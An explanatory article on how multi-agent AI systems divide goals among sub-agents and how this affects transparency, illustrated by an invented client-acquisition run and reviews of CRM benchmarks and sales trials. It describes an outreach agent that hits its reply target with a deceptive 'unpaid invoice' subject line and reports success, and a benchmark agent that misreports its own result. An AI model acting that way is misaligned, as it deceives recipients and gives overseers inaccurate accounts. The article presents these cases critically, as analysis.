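# How agentic AI systems divide a goal among sub-agents, and what this does to transparency, with client acquisition as the example

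## What does it mean for an AI system to divide a goal among agents?

An agentic AI system is software in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web or sending an email, rather than only answering questions as a plain chatbot does. Some of these systems give the whole job to one agent, while others split the goal into smaller ones and give each to a separate agent, which reports back. Developers split goals this way mainly for jobs with many parts that can be worked on at once, such as researching a large number of sources or changing many files of code. Winning new clients for a business is one such job, since it involves finding companies that might buy, reading up on each one, writing to them and following up on the replies. Dividing the job affects how well the system does it and how easily people can find out later what the system did and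 why.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a product description and a request for a sales email, it can write the email, but it needs a tool to send it. A tool is a function, such as searching the web or sending mail, that the surrounding software lets the model use. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input.

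An agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task by choosing actions, using tools and reacting to the results in a loop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent asked to find a company's head of purchasing might search the company's website, find no staff page, try the programme of a trade fair instead, and stop once it has a name, without anyone having planned those steps in advance. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes this ability the core of its definition, software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", and ranks systems by how much of a program's course the model controls. At the lowest level, the software only prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model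 chooses which branch of the program to run, then which function to use and with what settings, and then whether to continue and what to do next. This last level, called a "multi-step agent", is the first to include the loop.

Agents also differ from ordinary programs in what they work on. According to the 2026 paper *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, traditional software handles values and requests, while an agent handles "a desired future state, often expressed in natural language and incompletely specified". "Win us new clients" fits this description. It leaves open which clients, by when, at what cost and by what means, and whoever divides the goal has to fill those gaps.

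Everything the model takes into account at a given step has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the window held 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words. The lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory because the software would cut off anything beyond that limit. Windows have grown since. *Subagents in the SDK*, the current manual for Anthropic's agent-building kit, describes a setting that determines when an agent's history gets compressed, with a maximum of a million tokens. An agent that reads the full websites of several hundred prospective clients can still run out of room.

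### Orchestrator, sub-agent, brief

The ultimate goal is the outcome the user asks the whole system to achieve. Decomposition means dividing it into sub-goals, which are smaller outcomes meant to serve it, each assigned to one agent. For example, "list companies that might buy from us" is a sub-goal of "win us new clients". The orchestrator is the agent that divides the goal, assigns the sub-goals and combines the results. A sub-agent works on one sub-goal and reports back. In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator reads the user's question, plans a strategy and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, each with its own context window. When they report back, it either writes the answer or starts more sub-agents. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a lending example in which a planning unit assigns data extraction to one worker agent and credit scoring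 to another.

A sub-agent receives a sub-goal and a brief, which contains the instructions and information it should work from. Anthropic recommends that each brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In a client search, a brief might read: "List firms in the region that are advertising for bookkeepers. Return a table with name, size and website. Use job boards and the company register. Do not contact anyone."

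That brief does not mention selling anything. Whether a sub-agent also receives the ultimate goal depends on the design. In Anthropic's kit, a new sub-agent normally starts with its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and some project files. It receives none of the orchestrator's conversation, and the orchestrator can pass it only a single string of text. (The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the conversation so far.) The templates printed in *AOrchestra* (2026) and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), two research systems, do include the user's original question, alongside the assigned task, the tools and the number of steps left. The second template adds an instruction to address the whole question only when necessary.

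A sub-agent returns much less than it produces. In Anthropic's kit, the orchestrator receives only the sub-agent's final message, not the searches it ran or the pages it read, and this is true of forks too. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal assistants, rightly counts this as an advantage, because the orchestrator's context does not grow in proportion to the size of the job. But it also means that the agent writing the final answer has never had most of the evidence in its input.

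A handoff is any passing of work or results from one agent to another, such as when a research agent sends its note on a prospect to the agent that writes the email. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for cases where control moves to a specialist agent, which is then responsible for the next reply. It uses "agents as tools" for cases where a manager stays in charge and calls on specialists for bounded pieces of work.

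The trace is the stored record of what the agents read, wrote and did. One entry might hold a search query, the page it returned and the sentence an agent wrote from that page. When work is divided, the trace needs some way to show which agent did what. In Anthropic's kit, every message from inside a sub-agent carries the identifier of the call that started that sub-agent.

### The formal definition

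Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put these parts into a definition strict enough to count with. An agent system is

*S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω)

where *A* is a set of agents, *E* the environment they share, *C* the communication topology, meaning the pattern of who can send messages to whom, and Ω the orchestration policy. For client acquisition, *E* would take in the web, the firm's customer database and the mail system.

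Each agent has a reasoning policy (in practice the language model), a set of possible actions (tool calls and their settings), a memory, and a decision function π that turns the history so far into the next action. One step of work at time *t* runs as follows:

αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

The agent picks an action α based on its history h, and the environment returns an observation o. The software then appends both to the history, an operation written ⊕, and truncates the history if it exceeds the context window. The initial history h₀ contains only the task specification. For a sub-agent, that specification is essentially the brief, so any gap or mistake in the brief is present from the first action, and the sub-agent can correct it only if a later observation reveals it.

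A system is single-agent when *A* has one member and multi-agent when it has two or more. Kim and colleagues count reasoning loops. An agent that uses sixteen tools, or that rereads and corrects its own draft, is still one agent, because one running model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in a single sequence. Three sub-agents that run on the same model with different briefs count as three agents.

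The policy Ω determines how the system combines the sub-agents' outputs, whether the orchestrator can override them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, says orchestration can be viewed as the topology itself, the graph of agents and the links between them. Separating the policy from the topology still seems worthwhile, because two systems with identical links can differ in whether the orchestrator can override a sub-agent, and anyone trying to establish who was responsible for a decision will need to know that. The separation also allowed Kim and colleagues to vary the coordination while holding tools, prompts and computing budget constant. They found large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

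### Tool calls and fixed pipelines

An orchestrator starts a sub-agent the same way it uses a tool. In Anthropic's kit, it calls a tool named "Agent". *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework whose sub-agents are tools with an agent inside, and in OpenAI's *Handoffs* the model transfers a customer to a refund agent by calling a tool named "transfer_to_refund_agent". An ordinary tool, such as a lookup in the company register, runs the same code every time and returns a record. But a sub-agent asked to judge whether a company is a good prospect runs its own loop, in which it picks sources, chooses which leads to follow and which to drop, and returns a verdict. The orchestrator's own record contains only the call and the reply, so it doesn't show those choices.

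In a fixed pipeline, a programmer rather than a model divides the work. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process. For example, a script might fetch new company registrations every night, have a language model summarise each one, and paste the summaries into an email template. The script may call the model a hundred times, but the programmer divided the work once, and anyone with access to the code can read how.

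Real products don't always fit this distinction neatly. Anthropic itself lists the "orchestrator-workers" pattern among the workflows, although in that pattern a central model works out the subtasks from its input. A developer who uses the company's kit can also define the roles beforehand, such as a code reviewer that may only read files and a test runner that may execute commands, and let the model decide when to call on them. The roles are then fixed, but the model still decides how to divide each goal. This division matters more for transparency than the roles do, because if a model makes it during the run, no person has looked at it before it takes effect.

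The word "agentic" does not distinguish these systems, because sources define it differently. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several specialised agents that split a goal and coordinate, and call a single tool-using model an "AI agent". Anthropic applies "agentic systems" to fixed workflows as well as to more autonomous systems, and Mitchell and colleagues treat being agentic as a matter of degree. A product labelled "agentic" may therefore contain several agents, one or, on a strict reading, none.

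### Where the idea comes from

Computer programs were dividing goals long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Earl Sacerdoti built the planning programs ABSTRIPS and then NOAH, which started with a coarse plan and expanded each step into more detailed ones until they reached actions a robot could perform. Each did this within a single program, whereas Reid Smith's contract net protocol of 1980 spread the work over several machines. A manager announced a task, other nodes sent in bids, and the winner could split the task further and become a manager itself. By the 1990s, multi-agent systems were a research field. Jacques Ferber's definition from that period, which *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (2026) reproduces, already includes the feature that causes most of the trouble today: an agent perceives its environment only in a limited way and has at most a partial representation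 of it.

Those older systems ran on hand-written rules and symbolic reasoning, and Sapkota and colleagues point out that they adapted poorly to anything their designers had not foreseen. In 2023 two open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, put a language model in a feedback loop so that it could write its own task list and work through it. Systems of several such agents followed within the year. These agents send each other ordinary prose, whereas Smith's nodes exchanged messages in a set format. A prose brief can cover almost any task, but the agent that receives it can misread it.

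Commercial products followed in 2025. In March OpenAI released a programming library called the Agents SDK. *OpenAI Agents SDK*, by the software developer Simon Willison, says the library replaced an earlier research project called Swarm and let one agent hand execution over to another. In June Anthropic published an account of its research system. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a short commentary on that account, wrote that it had ended his doubts about running several prompts in parallel where one careful prompt would usually do. Delegation has since become a default in Anthropic's kit, where the model can now start a general-purpose sub-agent even if the developer has defined none. A program that prints only the final result doesn't show whether this happened, so the manual explains how to check.

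### Transparent to whom?

Transparency is the extent to which a given person can learn what the system did, why, and which part of it was responsible. Suppose a sales email congratulates a company on a second office it never opened. The mail log shows only that the system sent this text to this address on Tuesday morning. The reason is in the writing agent's brief, which contained a note about the new office and an instruction to open with good news. It is harder to tell which part was responsible, because the research agent may have misread a page about another company with the same name, or the orchestrator may have mixed up its notes on two prospects. Even a complete trace may not settle this if the research note was ambiguous and the writing agent misinterpreted it.

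The answers also depend on who is asking. The builder can in principle see everything, though usually only after deciding to record it. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not see why until they added full tracing. Their routine monitoring covers patterns of decisions and interactions but, to protect privacy, not the contents of conversations. The user sees what the orchestrator presents. In Anthropic's kit, that may be a summary of a sub-agent's report unless the orchestrator is instructed to keep the original wording. *Building effective agents* advises developers to show users the agent's planning steps, which helps explain why the agent acted as it did, at least as far as the plan covers it.

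The company that received the email is an affected outsider. It has only the email and may well not know that software wrote it. An auditor, such as a regulator or the firm's own compliance officer, can demand more information, but usually arrives after the run is over and must rely on whatever traces the builder kept.

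## What does a client acquisition workflow look like when agents share the work?

Suppose the owner of a small bookkeeping firm gives an agentic system one instruction: win 10 new clients this quarter and spend no more than $10,000 on it. The firm, the companies it approaches, the agents and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The system consists of an orchestrator and six sub-agents. The market research agent works out what kind of company is likely to buy, and the prospecting agent finds matching companies. The qualification agent decides which are worth writing to. The outreach agent writes to them and answers their replies, the scheduling agent books meetings, and the records agent updates the firm's customer database. The firm's staff hold the meetings and sign the contracts.

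### From ten clients to 5,000 companies

The orchestrator starts from the ten clients and works backwards. It assumes that 40% of the companies found will qualify, that 5% of those will reply to a message, that half of the replies will lead to a meeting, and that 20% of the meetings will end in a signing. The number of companies to find, *N*, is then

*N* = 10 / (0.40 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.20) = 10 / 0.002 = 5,000

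On these assumptions, of the 5,000 companies found, 2,000 qualify and get a message, 100 reply, 50 agree to a meeting and 10 become clients. The budget comes to $2 per company found, far too little to pay a person to research each one. The orchestrator turns these figures into sub-goals.

| Agent | Receives | Returns | Sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research | The firm's services, prices and client list | A profile of likely buyers | A profile that at least 5,000 companies fit |
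| Prospecting | The profile | A table of companies and contacts | 5,000 companies |
| Qualification | The table and a list of criteria | A verdict and a reason for each company | 2,000 qualified companies |
| Outreach | The qualified companies and a description of the service | The replies, with a summary of each | 2,000 messages and 100 replies |
| Scheduling | The summaries and the staff's calendars | Booked meetings and briefing notes | 50 meetings |
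| Records | Reports from the other agents | Database entries and weekly totals | A complete entry for every company |

Only the orchestrator has the goal of ten signings, which it doesn't share with any of the six sub-agents. The number of signings is the last figure to come in, often weeks after the messages that led to them.

The sub-goals are also averages. Even if all 50 meetings happen and each has an independent one-in-five chance of success, the chance of ten or more signings is only about 56%. Because the rates multiply, small errors in them compound. If all four are a tenth lower than assumed, 5,000 companies yield between six and seven clients.

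### One company, from first search to signature

Dunmore Joinery makes fitted kitchens and employs 40 people. Before any agent finds it, the market research agent reads the client list and price sheet of the firm seeking clients. It then returns a short profile of the clients to look for: owner-run manufacturers and trades with 10 to 80 employees, no finance department and, ideally, a vacancy for a bookkeeper.

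The prospecting agent receives that profile and a brief that specifies a table with five columns: name, size, contact person, email address and reason for inclusion. It finds Dunmore's job-board advertisement for a part-time bookkeeper. It then reads a dozen pages across the company's website and its entry in the company register, and returns one row. The row lists Ana Reyes, the office manager, as the contact person and "advertising for a bookkeeper" as the reason for inclusion.

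The qualification agent gets the row and three criteria: the right size, no accounts department, and no existing contract with the firm. It checks the company's staff page and the firm's customer database, and notices that the job has been open for three months. It returns the row marked "qualified", with the unfilled job as the reason.

The outreach agent receives the row, the verdict and a description of the service. It writes to Reyes, mentions the vacancy and offers to take over the books until she finds someone. Two days later she asks what this would cost for a company of Dunmore's size. The agent sends a price range, and she agrees to talk. The agent then passes a two-line summary to the scheduling agent: she is interested, has the price range and prefers mornings.

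The scheduling agent offers Reyes three mornings, books the one she picks and writes a briefing note for the salesperson. The records agent updates Dunmore's entry in the database after each handoff. Once a week it sends the orchestrator five totals: companies found, companies qualified, companies contacted, replies received and meetings booked. Dunmore adds one to each. The salesperson meets Reyes, and Dunmore signs a contract.

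The outreach agent writes its message from a row of about twenty words that summarizes a dozen web pages, which is enough detail in Dunmore's case.

### Fault one: the omitted request

Corin Bakery fits the profile just as well. Its contact page gives an email address above the sentence "Please do not contact us with sales offers." The prospecting agent reads the page to get the address. Its brief lists five columns, none of them for contact restrictions, so the row it returns includes the address but not the request.

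The qualification agent applies its three criteria and passes the bakery. The outreach agent has a standing instruction never to write to anyone who has refused sales messages. It looks the bakery up in the customer database, finds no refusal and sends the message. The owner complains to the firm. The prospecting agent's trace contains the page with the request, but no other agent received that page as input.

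### Fault two: the misleading subject lines

Suppose the orchestrator overestimated the reply rate, and only 3% of companies answer an honest message. After 1,000 messages, the outreach agent has 30 replies instead of the planned 50. Its brief is to get 100 replies and improve the messages as it goes. It tries several subject lines and finds that "Question about your unpaid invoice" gets far more replies than "Bookkeeping for small manufacturers". It uses the invoice line for the other 1,000 messages and gets 70 more replies, which brings the total to 100, so it reports that it has reached its sub-goal.

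Forty of those 70 replies come from people asking which invoice the message is about. The other 30 come from companies that would have answered an honest message too. Those 30 replies lead to 15 meetings and three signings, as many as the first 1,000 messages did, so the misleading line has more than doubled the replies without adding any clients.

The quarter ends with 100 replies, 30 meetings and six new clients. In the weekly totals, outreach is on target and scheduling is 20 meetings short. The scheduling agent worked correctly, but anyone who reads only those totals will suspect it of causing the shortfall.

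### Sales agents in business software

Software companies already sell agents for most of these roles. A product that covers the early steps is called an AI SDR, after the sales development representative, the employee who finds possible customers, or "leads", and gauges their interest. IBM's *Beyond automation* describes such a system as identifying, contacting and qualifying prospects before passing them to human sellers. Salesforce makes customer relationship management (CRM) software, the kind of database the records agent maintains. It says it built its own AI SDR because about 400 representatives faced millions of leads a year, and the company followed up only one in four. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the motive is plausible, and the $2 per company creates the same motive in the invented run.

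*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026), from the software company SAP, presents a more detailed design, listing 200 specialist agents for an orchestrator to choose from. Several closely match the invented ones. A segmentation agent picks out promising prospects from signals such as website activity. A lead flow agent fills in missing data and pre-qualifies each lead, an engagement agent writes to the lead, and a routing agent assigns it to a seller. A meeting assistant prepares and schedules the conversation and updates the customer record. A campaign agent tracks opens, clicks and responses and adjusts the outreach to raise engagement and conversion. This agent is vulnerable to fault two unless conversion carries enough weight, because the invoice subject line would improve at least the responses.

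The catalogue lists large savings for some of these agents, such as 90% fewer leads that someone has to reassign. The researchers did not test those figures, and they describe the catalogue as a research version of agent use cases at SAP, not an inventory of systems in production. They tested the orchestrator in a simulation, where each specialist was a mock agent that made a single call to a language model and released prepared information if the request identified the right customer, order or machine. They ran 208 scenarios from across the business, most of them unrelated to sales, and measured how much of the expected answer appeared in the orchestrator's final response. With fewer than ten agents to choose from, scores ranged from 74% to 98% depending on the type of scenario and the orchestrator. With 200 agents, they ranged from 32% to 82%. The larger catalogue may have made it harder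 to find the right agent, but the scenarios also differed between the two groups, so the results don't establish why scores dropped. The measure also doesn't penalise invented content, so even the high scores somewhat overstate the orchestrator's performance.

One set of scenarios resembles fault one. A mock agent deliberately left something out of its first answer, and the orchestrator had to notice the gap and ask again. With 200 agents available, an orchestrator that planned its calls in advance scored 32% on these scenarios, and one that decided step by step scored 59%, each with a margin of error of nearly 30 points. This was an easier problem than the bakery's. In the published example, the user had explicitly asked for the missing item, a forecast of equipment failure, so the orchestrator could compare the answer with the question, whereas nobody in the invented run had asked whether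 Corin Bakery accepted sales messages.

Dhanyamraju and colleagues also argue that the specialist agent, rather than the orchestrator, should decide whether a consequential action is safe, because the specialist knows the rules of its own domain. This is sensible, since an orchestrator in charge of 200 agents can hardly know the rules for payroll, invoicing and sales at once. But the specialist also needs the facts to which the rules apply. The outreach agent knew and followed the rule about refusals, but the bakery still got the message because the agent lacked those facts.

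Two smaller systems contain safeguards that the invented run lacks. *Bridging Search and CRM* (2026) describes a system that tries to win back an online shop's customers. A central orchestrator directs agents that interpret what the customer wants, gather outside information, retrieve products, write recommendations and check the facts in them. The system ran for 23 days in a live WhatsApp campaign. A fact-checking agent would catch a false statement about Corin Bakery, but probably not the missing request, because everything in the bakery's row was true.

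The other system, described in *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026), handles a later stage of the sale, revising price quotes for business customers. One language model makes each decision and derives a confidence level from the probabilities of the possible answers. When confidence is low, the system consults a second model, and it can refer a case to a human manager. Ordinary code calculates every price, and the models cannot override the firm's pricing rules. On the decisions it settled automatically, the system was as accurate as a rule-based program (0.894 for both). It made fewer commitments whose profit margin later fell below the permitted minimum (2.61% against 4.53%), but sent more cases to the manager.

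### CRMArena-Pro and its successors

Much of the public testing of agents on CRM work comes from Salesforce researchers. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two Salesforce databases with synthetic data, one for a company that sells to businesses (29,101 records) and one for a company that sells to consumers (54,569). They defined 19 tasks in sales, customer service and price quoting, and wrote 100 queries per task for each company. Another 480 queries tested how agents handle confidential data, bringing the total to 4,280. A single agent does each task, using two tools to search the database. It gets the whole request at once in the single-turn version, while in the multi-turn version a language model plays the user and reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for what it needs.

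The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 54.1% of the business-to-business tasks in the single-turn version and 35.1% in the multi-turn version. The figures for the consumer company were 58.3% and 30.0%. In nine of the 20 Gemini failures that the researchers examined, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed.

The average scores conceal large differences between kinds of work. In the single-turn business tests, the same model scored 83.0% on workflow execution, where the agent carries out set rules, and 41.0% on policy compliance, which includes checking whether a lead meets the company's criteria. If that pattern holds in practice, the qualification agent has a much harder job than the records agent, even though the two jobs look alike in a list of sub-goals.

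The confidentiality queries asked for other customers' personal data, internal figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. The correct response was to refuse. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of the time. Huang and colleagues then added an explicit instruction to decline such requests. In the single-turn version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, while its score on customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini reached the highest refusal rate, 62.9%, but it completed only 8.5% of its other tasks with or without the added instruction. An outreach agent with access to the customer database could get the same kind of question, for example if Reyes had asked what other joinery firms pay.

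These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their task scores are out of date. By October 2025, *CRMWeaver* (2025) reported 55.6% on the business tasks and 57.1% on the consumer tasks for a small model with specialised training and a long-term memory. The untrained version scored about 20%. An agent's score thus depends heavily on whether it was trained for such tasks, so a low score for a general-purpose model is weak evidence of what a purpose-built product can do.

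Salesforce has since published results on two newer benchmarks with similar names. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses CRMAgentBench, which has 97 tasks and scores sales development separately. Each task is a full conversation with a simulated customer, and the agent passes only if its actions, its answers and the resulting database entries are all correct. GPT-5.5 passed every sales development task, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each passed 95%. Koa, Salesforce's own model, trained for its CRM products, passed 84%, no more than the open model it started from. The percentages imply only 19 sales tasks, so 95% and 100% differ by one task.

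*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) ran a broader test, with sixteen systems and 555 tasks in nine areas of business. The systems fully completed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the tasks. The difference between these scores and the 2025 scores doesn't measure progress, because the tasks and the grading are different. Only 18 of the tasks were in sales. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 12.

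The benchmark's main contribution is to check what an agent did as well as what it said. For the four systems the researchers analysed this way, grading only the reply would have inflated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one case, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase correctly and awarded the customer 155 loyalty points. When the customer asked for more details, the agent claimed it had made up the first result, and it later ran the purchase again. Its actions, their order and its reply all passed the checks, and only the final balance of 310 points showed the error. In the invented client acquisition run, the corresponding check would compare the replies the outreach agent reported with the meetings and signings that resulted.

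Of the 555 tasks, 165 include a rule against some action, such as calling a certain tool or changing another customer's record. The system broke no such rule in 91.2% of the trials on these tasks, but it also did everything else the task required in only 66.8%. The first figure is not directly comparable with the much lower refusal rates in CRMArena-Pro, because the two tests measure different things and an agent can avoid a forbidden action by failing to act, as Banerjee and colleagues point out. Their reference system has policy gates, which stop a disallowed request before it changes any record. A gate that relied on the customer database would still have let the outreach agent's message to Corin Bakery through, because the bakery's request had never reached the database.

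Consistency is a separate problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the overall leader, averaged 85.53% over three rounds but succeeded in all three on only 78.20% of the tasks. An outreach agent that does roughly the same job 2,000 times in a quarter will therefore make mistakes on some companies that it would have handled correctly on another attempt.

Salesforce and Microsoft both test the kind of product they sell, but Microsoft's results are harder to rely on. Salesforce's researchers publish results in which their own model loses to competitors', which counts in their favour. Microsoft tested its Sales Research Agent, which answers managers' questions about sales data. *Sales Research Agent and Sales Research Bench* (Bhol, 2025) reports that the agent beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 13 points and ChatGPT-5 by 24.1 on a 100-point scale. Microsoft designed the scale, wrote the benchmark and ran the test.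 The scale rates the quality of text and charts and doesn't measure whether anyone sold more as a result.

Simulated customers add further uncertainty. SalesLLM, a benchmark of sales conversations in Chinese and English, has two versions, each with a different simulated customer. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that models' scores on the English scenarios correlate at only 0.24 between the two versions. A model that sells well to one simulated customer may do badly with another, and neither score forecasts real sales.

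### Studies with real customers

The firmest evidence comes from randomised experiments, nearly all on consumers who had already shown some interest. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on seven uses of generative AI at an online retailer, with groups of 30,000 to 13 million people. In one, run in September and October 2023, a single chatbot answered questions from a sample of 44,000 shoppers who had asked for help before buying. According to Tannenbaum's summary, it raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, mainly because more people bought, and returns and ratings did not get worse.

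Emails are closer to the outreach agent's work. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes three randomised trials that its researchers Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran at the wine seller Wine Access. AI-written and human-written marketing emails both increased purchases, and the AI-written ones cost a fraction as much. The recipients came from the company's 27,500 subscribers, though, so they had signed up for news about wine, unlike a joinery firm that gets a message from an unknown bookkeeper.

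The experiment in *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) is directly relevant to fault two. Mercari, an online marketplace, sent one group of lapsed users emails with subject lines from a fixed template, and another group emails with subject lines written by a language model. The experiment measured opens, clicks, purchases per person and unsubscriptions. A misleading subject line would do well on opens and clicks but badly on purchases and unsubscriptions. The bookkeeping firm could have compared its two subject lines in the same way if the records agent had stored which one each company received.

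Tannenbaum, who works for the company that sells Javo, ran the largest recent trial. Javo is a sales chat agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Between May and September 2026, he randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no agent, Javo, or a general-purpose model with the same tools and instructions. On sites with staffed live chat, he assigned a further group to human sales staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Of the people who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought something or took a comparable step, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. Each Javo conversation cost 1.8% as much as one with human staff.

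The design looks sound, with random assignment and measures fixed in advance, but the seller of the product ran the study, so it needs to be repeated independently. It also covers only the easier end of client acquisition, because visitors came to the website on their own and a single agent handled the conversation. Writing persuasive text is only a small part of a sales process. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), which draws on conversations from the same company's collection, raises the remaining question of whether a model can carry out the whole process, suited to the buyer, "with real execution rights".

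Whether customers know they are dealing with software can affect sales more than how good the software is. In a 2019 experiment on loan renewals, which Tannenbaum also summarises, chatbots sold as well as proficient employees when customers didn't know they were chatbots. When the company told customers at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The result predates current language models, and people may have grown used to chatbots since. Javo's greeting identifies it as an AI assistant, and it still made sales. But a firm that believes the 2019 figure has a strong commercial reason not to disclose its agents, and people like Ana Reyes would then have no way of knowing whether a person or an agent wrote to them.

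There appear to be no independent controlled studies of AI agents doing cold outreach to businesses, the core of the invented run, or of a full chain of agents from search to signed contract. The available evidence comes from the industry. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, compared 50,000 AI-written cold emails with 50,000 human-written ones. Of the AI-written emails, 4.1% got replies and 0.7% led to meetings, compared with 5.2% and 1.1% of the human-written ones. Recipients or their mail systems flagged 8% of the AI-written emails as spam, compared with 3% of the human-written ones. As the consultancy Something Inc. points out, the agency gathered the data from sales-software companies and matched the emails afterwards. The two groups may therefore differ in ways that the matching missed, and the difference between their rates is more reliable than the rates themselves.

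The invented reply rate of 5% is within a realistic range. *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (2020) cites an academic experiment in which investors answered 9.0% of the first 4,000 cold emails from start-ups and 5.3% of the last 4,000. Investors expect such pitches, so an ordinary company may well answer less often. The assumption that half of all replies lead to meetings looks far too high, since only about one in six do in the agency's figures for AI-written emails. At that agency's meeting rate, the bookkeeping firm's 2,000 messages would produce 14 meetings and about three clients, and the orchestrator would have to start with nearly 18,000 companies to get ten clients.

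## How does the system turn one goal into sub-goals?

In some systems a person divides the goal before the run starts, and in others the orchestrator divides it during the run. In the invented client acquisition run, the designer fixed the six roles and the orchestrator worked out the target for each one.

### Fixed roles and run-time division

A designer can test a fixed division before anyone relies on it, and every run then uses that division. But the designer has to foresee the work. *AOrchestra* argues that no predefined set of roles covers all the subtasks that come up in open-ended work, and that building the roles takes a lot of engineering. If a prospect asked the bookkeeping firm to fill in a data-protection questionnaire, none of the six agents would have that job. Anthropic gives a similar reason for letting the model divide the work in its research system. Each search depends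 on what the last one found, so nobody can write out the steps beforehand.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, combines the two, as the company's agent-building kit does. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, its built-in sub-agents include one for planning and one for searching code. Users can add their own specialists, and the model uses their description of each one to decide when to call on it, according to the product's manual. A vague description can therefore leave a good specialist unused. Long descriptions take up room in the context window, and the program displays a warning when the users' descriptions exceed 15,000 tokens in total.

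A model can also write the whole coordinating program. In an ordinary agent, a programmer's code runs the loop and determines what the model receives at each turn. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, used the model's own output as that code, so the model could prune its history, chain tool calls or start sub-agents. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 used this freedom mostly to manage its history. It tried to delegate only twice, which probably hurt its performance both times, and telling it to use several agents didn't help. O'Connor then set it small games that required delegation, such as collecting three sealed bids from sub-agents and picking the highest. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 19 of 24 trials, but in only 9 of 24 when the sub-agents had to run in the background. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22 of 24 background trials. The samples are small, but they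 suggest that the ability to delegate is improving quickly.

### From the question to a plan

Anthropic's Research system, as the company described it in June 2025, divides each question while running. For example, the owner of the bookkeeping firm might ask it which kinds of small manufacturer are most likely to outsource their accounts.

The lead agent reads the question and reasons in writing before it acts. It judges how complex the question is, which tools suit it, how many sub-agents to start and what role each should have. The part of its prompt that Willison quotes tells it to do "any necessary quick initial planning or investigation" itself and then start its sub-agents together, typically three, unless the question is straightforward. For the bookkeeping question, a quick search might suggest that the answer depends on trade, company size and local wages, which gives three sub-goals.

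The agent also has to work out which sub-goals depend on others. These three don't depend on each other, so three sub-agents can pursue them at once. A fourth sub-goal, such as listing the manufacturers in the most promising trade, has to wait for their results. In the 2025 system, the lead agent starts a set of sub-agents and waits for all of them to finish before continuing, so it leaves any sub-goal that depends on their results for a later round.

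Anthropic found that agents were bad at judging how much effort a question deserved. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries. The company therefore wrote rules of thumb into the lead agent's prompt:

| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10, with clearly divided responsibilities | No figure given |

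The rules set the number of agents by the difficulty of the question, but the lead agent still has to judge that difficulty. If it mistakes the bookkeeping question for a simple factual question, one agent will run a few searches and return whatever it finds.

### The brief

A good brief includes an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries. For the sub-goal about trades, it might read: "Find out which manufacturing trades most often outsource their bookkeeping. Return the top five, with one piece of evidence for each. Use trade-association surveys and job advertisements, not marketing pages. Leave company size and wages to the other agents." The lead agent has to supply the last sentence because the sub-agent has no information about the other agents' tasks.

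Anthropic learned the value of this detail when briefs without it caused problems. At first, the lead agent could write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A more precise objective would have prevented the misunderstanding, and boundaries would have prevented the duplication. Human testers also noticed that early agents preferred content farms, which are websites written to rank high in search results, to more authoritative pages that ranked lower. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped.

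The output format needs particular care because it determines what the next agent can find out. The brief for the prospecting agent specified five columns, and Corin Bakery's request not to receive sales offers fitted none of them. A sixth column headed "anything that affects whether we may contact this company" would have passed the request on to the outreach agent.

### Collecting results, revising the plan and stopping

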